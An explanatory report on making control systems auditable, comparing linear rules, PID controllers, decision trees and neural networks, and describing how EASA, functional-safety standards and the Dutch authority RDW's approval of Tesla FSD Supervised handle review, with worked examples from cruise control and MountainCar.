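# Choosing an interpretable controller that a review body can audit

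## What a controller is and what it means to audit one

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a system into actions on that system. A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature, compares it with the chosen temperature, and switches the heating on or off. Researchers who train such rules by computer usually call them policies. Controllers also fly aircraft, run chemical plants and keep cars apart on motorways. In many of these fields, a review body (a regulator, a certifier, an outside assessor or a company's own safety committee) must approve a controller before anyone uses it. How much that body can find out depends heavily on the controller's form. A reviewer can read a one-line rule in minutes but cannot read a neural network with thousands of weights, even if both drive the same car equally well.

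### The control loop

A controller computes an action from sensor measurements of a system. A motor, valve or brake carries out the action, and the sensors measure again. Control engineers treat this loop of sensing, computation and actuation as the central concept of their field. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the companion to a textbook on feedback, gives thermostats and cruise control as everyday examples. Because each action changes the measurements used to compute the next one, judging a controller requires considering the system it controls.

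Adaptive cruise control, which holds a car at a distance from the car ahead, shows all the parts. Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, describe the usual arrangement: a speedometer and a radar supply the car's own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them, and the controller sets the acceleration. Most systems aim for a constant time gap, meaning that the distance grows in proportion to speed. The safety standard ISO 15622 recommends between 0.8 and 2.2 seconds. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, write such a rule as one formula:

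acceleration = k₁ × (gap − standstill gap − time gap × own speed) + k₂ × (speed of car ahead − own speed)

The two gains, k₁ and k₂, set how strongly the car reacts to a wrong distance and to a difference in speed. Suppose both are 0.5, the standstill gap is 8 metres and the time gap is 1.5 seconds. At 20 metres per second the right distance is 8 + 1.5 × 20 = 38 metres. If the actual gap is 36 metres and the car ahead is travelling 1 metre per second slower, the formula gives 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × (−1) = −1.5 metres per second squared, so the car brakes. The calculation repeats a moment later with new sensor readings.

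The gap and the two speeds make up the state, which is everything the controller takes into account at one instant. The acceleration is the action. To compare controllers, designers score each step. This score, called the reward, might be a point for every second near the right distance, minus a penalty for hard braking. The total over one drive is the return. In reinforcement learning, a computer adjusts a controller by trial and error to raise this total, often giving later rewards slightly less weight. A high return means that the controller did well at what the designers chose to score, but it does not show how the controller did so. Liu (2026) points out in *Auditability Is Not One Property* that two controllers with identical returns may act differently in the same state.

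Changing the values of the gains and gaps gives a different controller of the same form. A policy class is the set of all controllers of one form, and training or tuning picks one of them.

| Policy class | What it looks like on paper |
|---|---|
| Linear | A weighted sum of the measurements for each action, like the cruise-control formula |
| Decision tree | A branching chart of yes-or-no questions ("gap under 30 metres?") ending in leaves, each with an action or a short formula |
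| Program or formula | A page of code with conditions and arithmetic, a list of if-then rules, or a single equation |
| Neural network | Tables of weights, about 4,500 of them for the cruise-control task if the network has two layers of 64 units |
| Partly symbolic | Readable rules about quantities such as "distance to pedestrian", plus the weights of a network that extracts those quantities from a camera image |
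| Hybrid | Parts from different classes and a rule for which one acts, such as a neural network with a simple braking rule as its fallback |

The standard small neural network is the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which passes the measurements through layers of weighted sums and applies a simple nonlinear function after each hidden layer. The borders between classes of controller are not sharp, since an oblique decision tree, for instance, also uses a weighted sum in each of its questions.

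### Reading, explaining and checking

The cruise-control formula is a surrogate, a simple model that people read in place of the complex controller it imitates. Manufacturers do not publish their controllers, so Gunter and colleagues drove a 2015 luxury electric car behind another vehicle in 18 tests, recorded speeds and gaps, and chose the values that made the formula best match the recordings. The car's real software may also respond to engine temperature or the slope of the road.

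An interpretable controller is one whose own structure a person can read directly. A post-hoc explanation is produced afterwards by a separate method. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, links the first to the question of how a model works and the second to the question of what else we can learn from it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original model everywhere, the developer could use it in place of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a reader can't tell from the explanation alone when it is wrong. Rudin was writing about predictions in courts and hospitals, but the same argument applies to controllers.

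Surrogates can still be useful. The fitted formula implied that a line of these cars would amplify some small disturbances as they passed backwards from car to car. Gunter and colleagues later tested seven different cars directly, without a formula, and Korbmacher and colleagues recount that every one had this fault at every setting tried. In a line of eight vehicles, a disturbance of 6 miles per hour grew to 19. The surrogate was right about this property, but it took a test of real cars to be confident of that.

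A readable form such as a decision tree in an application for approval can be either the controller or a description of another controller, and reviewers can mistake one for the other. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which covers more than 250 papers, lists 10 works in which the decision tree is the policy and 17 in which it is a surrogate for another policy. If the developer trained the tree to copy a neural network and then installs the tree, the tree is the controller and Rudin's objection no longer applies. If the network still runs the machine, the tree only describes the network.

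Auditability is the extent to which an outsider can check claims about a controller using the controller itself and its records. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) argue in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders can audit a system even if it is not transparent, as long as they have documentation, traceable data and access to logs, although transparency helps. The seven-car test is an example, since nobody read the manufacturers' code. *Statement 4* of the Australian government's technical standard for AI similarly describes auditability as the ability to trace and inspect decisions and processes across a system's life.

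*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software agents built on language models, shows that an audit can end in three verdicts: the system complied, it broke the rule, or the record is not enough to decide. One missing field can lead to the third verdict, even when the record is otherwise extensive. For example, a log of a car's every acceleration cannot show whether the car kept its distance if it leaves out the gap to the vehicle ahead.

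A readable controller still needs to be checked. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) includes a controller for rolling metal, written as a short Python function. An expert can see from the code that the rollers slow down once the force passes 70% of the equipment's limit, and can change that figure. A careful reader also finds that the branch labelled "conservative" never runs, because an earlier line always returns first. Someone skimming the code might well have been reassured by the label. The search that produced this function also produced dozens of others, each with practically endless combinations of inputs. The researchers added an automated audit because reading them all by hand was not feasible.

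### Following one decision and grasping the whole rule

Lipton's strictest test of transparency is simulatability, which means that a person can use the rule to work through every calculation from the inputs to the output in reasonable time. The test can require the person either to follow a single decision or to hold the whole rule in mind. These two versions are nearly the same for a linear rule, because every decision uses every term.

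In a decision tree, explaining one decision can be much easier than checking the whole controller. Each decision follows a single path from the top question to one leaf. Adding a level to a full tree adds one question to each path and doubles the number of leaves. A full tree with four levels has 15 questions and 16 leaves, and the whole chart fits on a page. With ten levels, a decision still takes only ten answers, but the tree has 1,023 questions and 1,024 leaves. An investigator can find out in a minute or two why the car braked at a particular moment. But a certifier who wants to know whether the car ever speeds up towards a stationary obstacle has 1,024 leaves to consider, and the fault may be in just one of them.

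Lipton concludes that no form is interpretable in itself, and that a deep tree, an unwieldy list of rules or a linear rule with very many inputs could be less transparent than a compact neural network. For example, a network with two layers of four units would need only 41 weights for the cruise-control task, and a patient person could do the arithmetic. But the 41 numbers probably would not mean anything to that person, and simulatability does not require them to. Lipton uses a separate term, decomposability, for the requirement that each input, parameter and step make sense on its own.

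Developers who want a tree that people can grasp whole usually cap its depth, as *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) does. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) applies both of Lipton's senses to controllers. It uses the time a computer takes to work out one action as a proxy for the first, and the size of the written-out controller as a proxy for the second. It also shows that how much a reader can learn from a controller depends on how the developer writes the file. Its example is a linear controller for MountainCar, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill. One version loads a packaged file and calls a function, so a reader learns nothing about the rule. The other writes out the same kind of rule as three weighted sums with nine numbers in all, and the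 car takes the action with the largest sum.

### The questions a reviewer brings

A review body rarely asks whether a controller is interpretable. Its questions are more specific:

1. What will it do in this situation?
2. Can it ever do that?
3. Which inputs does it use?
4. Is the file under review the one that will run?
5. What happens after an update?

To predict what the controller will do at a single instant, the reviewer calculates its output from its current inputs. This requires simulatability in the sense of being able to follow one decision. If the policy chooses partly at random, the calculation gives a set of probabilities. Predictions over a longer period must also account for the feedback loop, because the controller's actions affect its later inputs. To predict where the car will be in 30 seconds, the reviewer has to repeat the calculation many times, and needs a model of the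 car, the road and the driver ahead as well as the controller's rule.

Test drives cannot prove that a controller will never do a particular thing, because they cannot cover every possible state. Kohler and colleagues give the example of asking whether a simulated lunar lander's controller would push the craft downwards in any state close to the ground. For simple rules, algebra can sometimes answer such a question. Korbmacher and colleagues state the condition under which a line of cars damps disturbances. For the cruise-control formula, it reduces to k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2, where T is the time gap and k₁ and k₂ are the gains. With both gains at 0.5, the shortest time gap that meets the condition is about 1.24 seconds, so a car set to 0.8 seconds, the bottom of the ISO range, would amplify some disturbances. This result covers every small disturbance, but it applies only to the formula, which leaves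 out the delays in a real car's sensors and brakes.

Surrogates are most misleading about which inputs a controller uses. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, and its formula is secret. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that the fitted model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history, so the surrogate could approximate the scores using an input that COMPAS never had. A reviewer who has the actual rule can read its list of inputs, but needs more care to judge what each one contributes. Lipton notes that the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity.

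Every other answer in an audit depends on whether the file under review is the one that will run. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) includes among the basic matters for review whether anyone can still locate the exact version that the developers evaluated. The usual tool for checking a file's identity is a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer derives from the file and that changes if anyone alters it. Liu chains these fingerprints through the log of a run, then replays the recorded actions in the simulator to confirm that they lead to the recorded results. This shows that the log is intact and consistent, but not that whoever made the recording was honest. Liu did not test replay on different hardware. The reviewer also needs the settings along with the weights, because the same network can either draw its actions at random from its probabilities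 or always take the most likely one. Liu found that rules extracted under the first setting gave misleading results under the second.

A developer who retrains a network and reports the same return and similar-looking rules has not shown that the new controller behaves like the approved one. Liu trained eight small neural networks on the same task, varying only the random starting point, and extracted if-then rules from each network's behaviour. The rule sets overlapped substantially, but on fresh states the networks chose the same action only 51.4% of the time, no better than chance. The study covers two simple benchmark tasks, and training from scratch is a more drastic change than slightly adjusting an existing network.

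## What approval bodies require and what they have accepted

Whether a review body insists on a readable controller depends largely on the industry. European aviation regulators are still drafting rules for software that learns from data. Engineers who assess machine safety equipment have a classification that favours transparent models. Vehicle authorities have been the most willing to accept unreadable controllers. In April 2026, the Dutch authority relied on tests and driving data to approve a driving system built on neural networks that nobody can read.

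### Aviation: rules still in draft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft designs for the EU. For conventional software, an applicant breaks the requirements for the whole system down into requirements for each part, then shows that every part meets its own. This works badly for a neural network because an inspector can't trace a requirement such as "start raising the nose 15 metres above the runway" to any particular weight. EASA counts this mismatch among its main concerns about AI and addresses it with learning assurance, which moves the scrutiny from the code to the data and the training. Aviation Today (2021) quoted the agency on the hardest part, guaranteeing that a model trained on a sample of data will also perform adequately on new operational data.

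EASA has developed the idea in a series of concept papers. The first, from December 2021, covered machine learning that assists people, and Issue 02, from March 2024, added systems that share work with them. The papers are not law. In Issue 02, EASA calls its objectives usable but not yet definitive, although it may apply them to a particular aircraft by citing them in that project's certification documents. EASA (2026) released a draft of Issue 03 in June and took comments until 12 August.

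The formal rules are moving more slowly. In November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for aviation in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Public comments closed in March 2026, but EASA had not responded to them by September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), a report from the agency's AI conference. A second proposal would build the general specifications into the rules for each branch of aviation. EASA planned it for 2026, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, but had not published it by September.

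The November proposal covers only some controllers. EASA sorts AI into levels by the role people play. Level 0 covers automated gathering and analysis of information, and Level 1 covers assistance to a person. At Level 2 the system decides or acts while people oversee it, and at Level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention. A controller that flies an aircraft therefore belongs to Level 2 or 3, but the proposal stops at Level 2. It also covers only supervised and unsupervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples or finds patterns in unlabelled data. It excludes reinforcement learning, the method behind many of the controllers in the research literature. Taken literally, the proposal would cover an autopilot network that learned by copying recorded flights but not an identical network that learned by trial and error in a simulator. EASA's concept papers first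 address reinforcement learning in the draft Issue 03, together with Level 3 and symbolic AI.

An EASA (2026) paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities sets out the main contents of an applicant's file. Applicants should describe what the system is for, the conditions in which it may operate, the human role, the data sources, the validation evidence and the plan for monitoring it in service. They should also show how they selected and labelled the data, and that the model copes with unusual cases. EASA emphasises data because the behaviour of a learned model "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". A review body that received only the finished network, even with its structure well documented, would lack much of the evidence EASA wants.

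EASA's Issue 02 divides explainability into two kinds. Development and post-operations explainability is for the engineers who build and certify a system and for those who investigate it after an incident. Operational explainability is for the people who use the system, such as a flight crew. For both, EASA asks for information about the system's function, limits, assumptions and outputs, at a level that suits the situation. An applicant doesn't have to use a controller whose structure people can read. A separate explanation method might be enough if the certifier trusts it.

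Still, the controller's form affects how hard the work is. EASA notes in Issue 02 that aviation's high safety standards are pushing some applicants towards knowledge-based (symbolic) AI, which reasons from explicit facts and rules. EASA's plans also include hybrid AI, which combines such rules with learned models. But Issue 02 gives objectives only for machine learning, so guidance for the more readable forms of AI took longer than guidance for neural networks. The delay matters less for a rule whose gains an engineer chose by hand, because the existing methods for conventional software already apply.

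Developers who use machine learning to find a simple controller may also have an advantage. EASA says that AI tools may not need qualification, a formal demonstration that they are reliable, if someone fully and independently verifies their output. A company might therefore use a learning program to search for a short formula and then have engineers verify the formula. Engineers could hardly verify a network with thousands of weights in the same way, so the training process would remain part of the evidence.

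### Functional safety: how far existing standards reach

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its protective systems working correctly. For example, a press may have a system that stops it when a hand breaks a light beam. Under the parent standard, IEC 61508, engineers identify each hazard, decide how far a safety function must reduce the risk, and document how they designed and tested that function. An assessor then judges this documentation. The greater the required risk reduction, the more independent of the design team the assessor must be.

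Established functional safety standards do not cover AI, and some forbid it, as ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) states. That document, usually called TR 5469, is a technical report, so it informs engineers but sets no requirements for certifying a product. It divides AI technology into three classes, according to whether engineers can apply existing safety standards to it.

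| Class | Can engineers apply existing functional-safety standards? | Controllers likely to belong here |
|---|---|---|
| I | Yes, to both development and review | A linear rule based on known physics, or a small fixed tree |
| II | Only partly, but they can identify further methods to supply the missing evidence | A large tree learned from data, or a neural network with a narrow and well-defined task |
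| III | No, and they know of no sufficient set of further methods | A large network that drives from camera images in open traffic |

The placements in the last column follow from the reasoning in the document's introduction. Where scientists understand how the important quantities relate, a model can be transparent and sufficiently complete, and engineers can demonstrate that it is compatible with the safety requirements. The cruise-control formula is an example because gap, speed and braking obey known mechanics. If no scientific model exists, the learned one may be neither transparent nor complete, and its compatibility is hard to demonstrate. A network that steers from camera images has this problem because no known equation describes what a pedestrian looks like.

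Trees are harder to classify. A finished tree is ordinary code, and an assessor can follow every branch. But if a program chose the thresholds from data, there may be no requirement that justifies braking at 31.7 metres rather than 30. Engineers can supply the missing justification by writing down, for each leaf, why its action is safe in the situations that lead to it. This is realistic for 16 leaves but hardly for 1,024. A linear rule fitted to data from a poorly understood chemical process has the same weakness, even though it is only one line long.

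The other half of the scheme is the usage level, which describes how directly the AI is involved in the safety function. At level A, the AI works inside the safety system, either making the system's decisions or helping with a task such as diagnosing faults. At level B, engineers use AI only while they develop the safety system. Level C is for AI outside the safety function that can still affect it, for example by making emergencies more frequent. At level D, engineers have separated the AI from the safety function well enough that it cannot affect it.

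Under the usage levels, developers can use an unreadable controller without certifying it as a safety function. Suppose a large network moves a robot arm, while a simple separate circuit cuts the power whenever someone steps within reach. The network cannot prevent the stop, so it belongs at level C or D, and the strictest requirements apply to the circuit. TR 5469 expressly covers this use of conventional safety functions around AI-controlled equipment, which is a form of run-time guard. If the developers instead let the network decide when to cut the power, it moves to level A. If it is also in Class III, an assessor would have no established method for approving it.

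For technology outside Class I, engineers choose the properties that the safety function needs, then look for ways to achieve them at each of three stages in building and running the model. TR 5469 also explains why this is difficult. Often the right behaviour has not been specified in advance, so it is unclear what should count as passing a test. Operating conditions may also drift from those in the training data. The committee has drafted a successor, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. Because it is a technical specification, assessors can check a product against it.

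From 20 January 2027, the EU Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to have a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Manufacturers may assess most other machinery themselves. The requirement depends on how a component gets its behaviour, not on whether a person can read the result. A safety component that keeps learning in the factory is plainly covered, even if it only adjusts the weights of a short linear rule, while a decision tree that an engineer wrote by hand is not. It is less clear whether the requirement covers a network whose weights the manufacturer froze before sale, because "self-evolving" could refer to its training or only to learning during use.

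### Road vehicles: an approval based on tests

In the EU, a national authority must approve a type of vehicle or component before manufacturers can put it on the road. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the authority checks afterwards. The Dutch authority, RDW, approved Tesla's FSD Supervised in April 2026. The system, which Tesla now calls Tesla Assisted Driving, takes over many driving tasks, but RDW stresses that the car is not self-driving. Drivers remain responsible. They may take their hands off the wheel, but they must watch the road and be able to take over at once. Sensors monitor their eyes and check whether their hands are free. Drivers who are repeatedly inattentive temporarily cannot switch the system on.

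UN Regulation 171 sets the requirements for driver control assistance systems. *ADAS L2 developments*, by RDW officials Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026), explains why an end-to-end system may not meet all of them. Such a system is one large learned model that turns sensor data directly into control signals. A traditional system has separate stages for sensing, planning and acting, so engineers can write a limit on steering or acceleration into one of the stages. Developers of an end-to-end model sometimes have no practical way to enforce a specific limit. The traditional tests are also poorly suited to end-to-end models because they rely on a system behaving the same way each time.

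Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval regulation allows exemptions for new technologies that are incompatible with the rules. The manufacturer has to state why the technology is incompatible, describe the measures that keep it at least as safe as the rules would, and present test results that prove this. None of these conditions requires the manufacturer to explain how the technology reaches its decisions. The exemption was not created for neural networks, and Ford had already used it for hands-free driving on motorways.

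RDW spent more than 18 months on the assessment. According to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, testing took more than 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads, including in busy city traffic and extreme weather, and RDW itself did more than 1,000 test runs. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving with the system in Europe. To judge safety, RDW compared test vehicles with FSD Supervised to recent Teslas without it. It checked how Tesla had collected the data, and its own data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis. Tesla contributed 1.6 million kilometres of road data, 4,500 track tests and 13,000 ride-along evaluations, according to The Next Web (2026).

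Gouweleeuw and Mostert describe an assessment process for this type of system that includes a "driving behaviour exam", an audit of the manufacturer's whole organisation, a review of its safety concept and a check of its simulation tools. In the exam, as in a learner driver's test, examiners can judge how the system drives without knowing how it makes each decision.

The approval was at first valid only in the Netherlands, but other member states may recognise it for their own roads. Nearly a dozen had done so by 25 November, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). Approval for the whole EU needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing 65% of the population. The committee's meeting has moved from 1 December to 15 December, and according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), a vote is possible then.

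### Can tests take the place of reading?

Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that data is the only realistic basis for approving a system like this, because nobody can expect formal proofs of safety for such complex models at this stage. The system's behaviour depends on its training data and on the data it receives in operation. Engineers write a conventional controller's assumptions into equations that a reviewer can inspect, but a learned controller's assumptions are implicit in the data, so Ullrich and colleagues conclude that assessors need data to check them. If an assumption is wrong, the developer can either restrict where the system may operate or change the system. Ullrich and colleagues also want monitoring to continue in service, and RDW has required Tesla to report every month instead of every year for this purpose.

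RDW said in June that nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". If a type of incident occurs at a constant rate and none has occurred in n kilometres, a statistical rule of thumb gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/n. For 24 million kilometres, that limit is about one incident per 8 million kilometres. Deaths on western European roads are much rarer, roughly one for every few hundred million kilometres, so ordinary drivers in ordinary cars would probably also have covered 24 million kilometres without a fatal crash. The record is better evidence about less serious crashes, depending on which incidents RDW counts as relevant.

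These figures also describe the network and its driver together, so a mistake by the network doesn't become an incident if the driver brakes in time. RDW openly relies on this arrangement, attributing the system's safety to strict monitoring of the driver. It called the system safer than other driver assistance systems in April and "at least as safe" in June.

The main critic in Europe is the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation. Within days of the approval, it sent RDW nine questions (*Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised*, 2026). It asked whether anyone had explicitly tested the system at night, and how the car responds to a driver holding a phone. It also asked how RDW had assessed the risk that drivers come to rely on the system too much over weeks or months. American investigators had recently concluded that overreliance on assisted driving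 contributed to two fatal crashes. Another US investigation concerned whether FSD detects when glare has impaired its cameras. RDW responds to such comparisons by saying that the European and American versions use different software.

Much of the dispute is about who can see the evidence. Tesla asked for its safety file to stay sealed, according to *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026). RDW says that commercially sensitive information limits what it can publish, and it gives no crash rates in its explanation for the two groups of cars it compared. Independent researchers said the safety statistics Tesla gave RDW were misleading marketing, according to *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (NL Times, 2026). RDW denied that Tesla had misled it, according to *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla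 misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (NL Times, 2026). RDW may well have enough evidence for a verdict, but without the figures outsiders are in the situation Nian and colleagues describe, where the record is insufficient to decide.

In its letter to transport ministers, *Tesla “FSD (Supervised)”* (2026), ETSC urged them not to recognise the Dutch approval until there was meaningful safety evidence from Dutch roads and someone other than the manufacturer had publicly answered its questions. ETSC asked, among other things, who would investigate a serious crash, noting that Europe has no equivalent of the US National Transportation Safety Board.

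A readable controller would answer only some of these objections. Studying it would not show whether drivers stop paying attention after three months, and publishing the test data would do more to settle the argument over Tesla's statistics. Readability would help most with situations that nobody has tested. A reviewer can work out how the cruise-control formula responds to a gap that no test car encountered, but can only guess from similar cases how an end-to-end network would respond to an unfamiliar junction in low sun. Tests can therefore support a claim that one system is at least as safe as another on average, which is close to what Article 39 requires, but they are a poor substitute for reading the controller or proving how it behaves when something must never happen.

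### Changes after approval

In November 2026 RDW approved its first widely reported changes to the Tesla system. Drivers had been able to let the car exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, and Germany was among the countries that objected. The new maximum is 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). The setting also returns to zero each time the car starts, according to the Chinese news report *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (IT之家, 2026). RDW concluded that the changes would not harm how the system works or have unexpected effects, so it left the approval documents unchanged and informed the nine other countries that had adopted them. Germany had said that it would vote for EU-wide approval if Tesla renamed the system and accepted the 10% cap.

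The governments could bargain over this point because the margin is a single number with an obvious meaning, though tests are still needed to check whether the network keeps to it in every situation. When a network is retrained, officials have no such number to discuss. Gouweleeuw and Mostert say that the authority assesses how software updates affect the exemptions, but their outline gives no threshold for requiring new tests. Ullrich and colleagues argue that even fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing network for a particular task, makes all earlier proofs and validations obsolete. Liu's eight networks are a reason to take this seriously, because they earned similar returns but often chose different actions. If Ullrich and colleagues are right, the 1.8 million test kilometres are evidence only about the software versions used to drive them.

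Under the functional safety standard IEC 61508, engineers analyse the impact of a modification and return to the earliest stage of development it affects. This assumes that the controller stays the same between modifications. TR 5469 warns that continuous learning undermines verification, because the controller's behaviour drifts from what engineers tested. The simplest remedy is to freeze the controller and treat every retraining as a modification. Under the Machinery Regulation, anyone who makes a substantial modification, physical or digital, that the manufacturer did not plan takes on the manufacturer's duties and may have to obtain a new assessment.

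Existing aviation rules divide design changes into minor ones, which an approved design organisation can sign off, and major ones, which normally go to EASA. For AI, EASA also expects control over which version is in use, a process for managing changes, and monitoring for data that no longer resembles the training data. Until EASA's AI rules are final, applicants will have to agree with the agency on how to classify a retrained network.

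A change to a simple controller can be much easier to review. Suppose a carmaker raises the first gain in the cruise-control formula, k₁, from 0.5 to 0.6 and leaves k₂ at 0.5. The reviewer can put the new value into the condition for damping disturbances, k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2, and find that the shortest acceptable time gap falls from about 1.24 to 1.17 seconds. The carmaker would still have to test the real car, which has sensor and brake delays, but both sides would know beforehand what the change should do.

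## Linear controllers

A linear controller multiplies each measurement by a fixed number, sums the results and adds a constant. In symbols, u = Kx + b, where u is the action, K holds the multipliers (the gains), x lists the measurements and b is the constant. If there are several actions, K is a table with one row for each action and one column for each measurement. Each entry is the amount that action changes when that measurement increases by one unit.

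The cruise-control formula has this form. With both gains at 0.5, a time gap of 1.5 seconds and a standstill gap of 8 metres, it multiplies out to:

acceleration = 0.5 × gap − 1.25 × own speed + 0.5 × speed of car ahead − 4

An extra metre of gap adds 0.5 metres per second squared to the acceleration, whether the gap is 10 metres or 100. Because this effect is constant, a reviewer can answer some questions in a line or two. To check whether the car ever speeds up towards a stationary obstacle, the reviewer sets the speed of the car ahead to zero. The acceleration is then positive whenever the gap exceeds 8 + 2.5 × own speed. At 30 metres per second, the car still accelerates towards a stationary car 84 metres away. Stopping in that distance takes an average deceleration of more than 5 metres per second squared, which is hard braking, so a certifier would want to know what other system deals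 with stationary obstacles.

### PID control and gain scheduling

Most industrial controllers use a linear rule called PID (proportional-integral-derivative) control. The error is the difference between the desired value and the measured one. A PID controller's output is the sum of three terms, which are proportional to the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. If x lists these three quantities, K has just three entries. Many designers leave out the rate-of-change term, which gives a PI controller.

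In *OperAItor* (2026), AI agents help run a chemical plant, but eight PI controllers still handle the basic regulation, recalculating their outputs once a minute. One of them controls the reactor's temperature by adjusting the heating of its jacket. Suppose its gain is 2 percentage points of heating power per degree and its integral time is 10 minutes. An operator can then predict without a computer that if the reactor stays one degree too cold, the controller will add 2 points at once and another 2 over each 10 minutes that the error lasts.

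A 2002 survey of American petrochemical, power and manufacturing plants found PID in 97% of basic control loops, and a Japanese study from 1989 found it in over 90%, according to *PID Tuning via Desired Step Response Curve Fitting* (2025). Engineers still set most PID gains by changing the target, watching the response and adjusting by judgement, as *Model-Free PID Tuning by Step-Response Inspection* (2026) describes. Certifiers can treat a rule like this as conventional software. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning have studied such rules less. Of the 54 works that Saulières lists as learning a readable policy directly, only four produce an equation of any kind.

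One set of gains may not suit every situation. For example, an aircraft's control surfaces have much more effect at high speed than at low speed. Engineers handle this with gain scheduling, using a different linear rule for each operating condition. In industry, the schedule is often a lookup table of precomputed PID gains, according to *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024). A reviewer can read each row as a separate linear rule, but must also check the switching. Even if each rule shrinks errors when used alone, repeatedly switching between rules can make errors grow, because each rule may let an error grow briefly before shrinking it.

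### Working through a printed rule

In MountainCar, the exercise with the underpowered car in a valley, the controller knows only the car's position and velocity. Position runs from −1.2 on the left to 0.6 on the right, with the bottom of the valley near −0.5 and the goal at 0.5. Velocity is positive when the car moves right and cannot exceed 0.07 in either direction. In the linear rule that Kohler and colleagues print, the highest of three scores decides the action:

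- push left: 0.969 × position − 30.830 × velocity + 0.575
- coast: −0.205 × position + 22.592 × velocity − 0.63
- push right: −0.763 × position + 8.237 × velocity + 0.054

For a car at rest at −0.5, the scores are about 0.09, −0.53 and 0.44, so the controller pushes right. If the car is rolling left at 0.02, the scores are about 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so the controller pushes left. This makes sense because pushing in the direction of travel builds up the swing the car needs to get out of the valley.

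Two example states say little about the rest, but algebra covers them all. The score for left exceeds the score for right when 1.732 × position + 0.521 > 39.067 × velocity, or roughly when velocity < 0.0443 × position + 0.0133. Coasting beats pushing right when velocity > 0.0477 − 0.0389 × position, and beats pushing left when velocity > 0.0226 + 0.0220 × position. Together these three lines divide all possible states among the three actions:

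| Position | Pushes left if velocity is | Pushes right if velocity is | Coasts if velocity is |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | below −0.031 | above −0.031 | never |
| −0.5 | below −0.009 | −0.009 to 0.067 | above 0.067 |
| 0 | below 0.013 | 0.013 to 0.048 | above 0.048 |
| 0.3 | below 0.027 | 0.027 to 0.036 | above 0.036 |
| 0.45 | below 0.032 | never | above 0.032 |

The last column shows that a car climbing fast towards the goal stops pushing, which is surprising but probably does little harm when the car has enough speed to coast to the top. The bottom row is more worrying because the car never pushes right beyond a position of about 0.41, where the three lines meet, although the goal is still ahead. With the simulator's standard equations, a car at 0.45 moving right at 0.01 would reach the goal if it pushed right. Under this rule it pushes left, stops at about 0.48 and rolls back into the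 valley. Test runs would not reveal this fault if the car always arrived faster.

### A readable rule depends on a model of the system

Even after understanding every gain, a reviewer still has to find out what happens when the controller acts on the real system repeatedly. In the simplest case, one number determines this. Suppose an error x grows by 20% at each step without intervention, so that x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), and the controller applies u(t) = −0.5x(t). Substituting the rule gives x(t+1) = 0.7x(t), so an error of 10 shrinks to 7, then 4.9, and is about 0.3 after ten steps.

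Now suppose the model was wrong and the true factor is 1.6. The same controller gives x(t+1) = 1.1x(t), and after ten steps the error has grown from 10 to about 26. The controller's file has not changed, so reading it more carefully would not reveal the danger. But the reviewer can calculate how wrong the model can be before the controller becomes unsafe. Errors die out as long as the combined factor, which is the system's own factor minus 0.5, lies between −1 and 1. For a system whose errors grow by themselves, this controller is therefore safe if the system's factor is below 1.5. The developer then has to show that the real system's factor stays below 1.5, including when a valve is worn or a tank is nearly empty.

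With several measurements, the system's equation becomes x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), where A describes how the system evolves by itself and B how the actions affect it. A controller u = Kx turns this into x(t+1) = (A + BK)x(t). The eigenvalues of A + BK correspond to the single factor above, and errors shrink to zero if every eigenvalue has a magnitude below 1. A computer can check this almost instantly, though proofs for nonlinear systems are harder.

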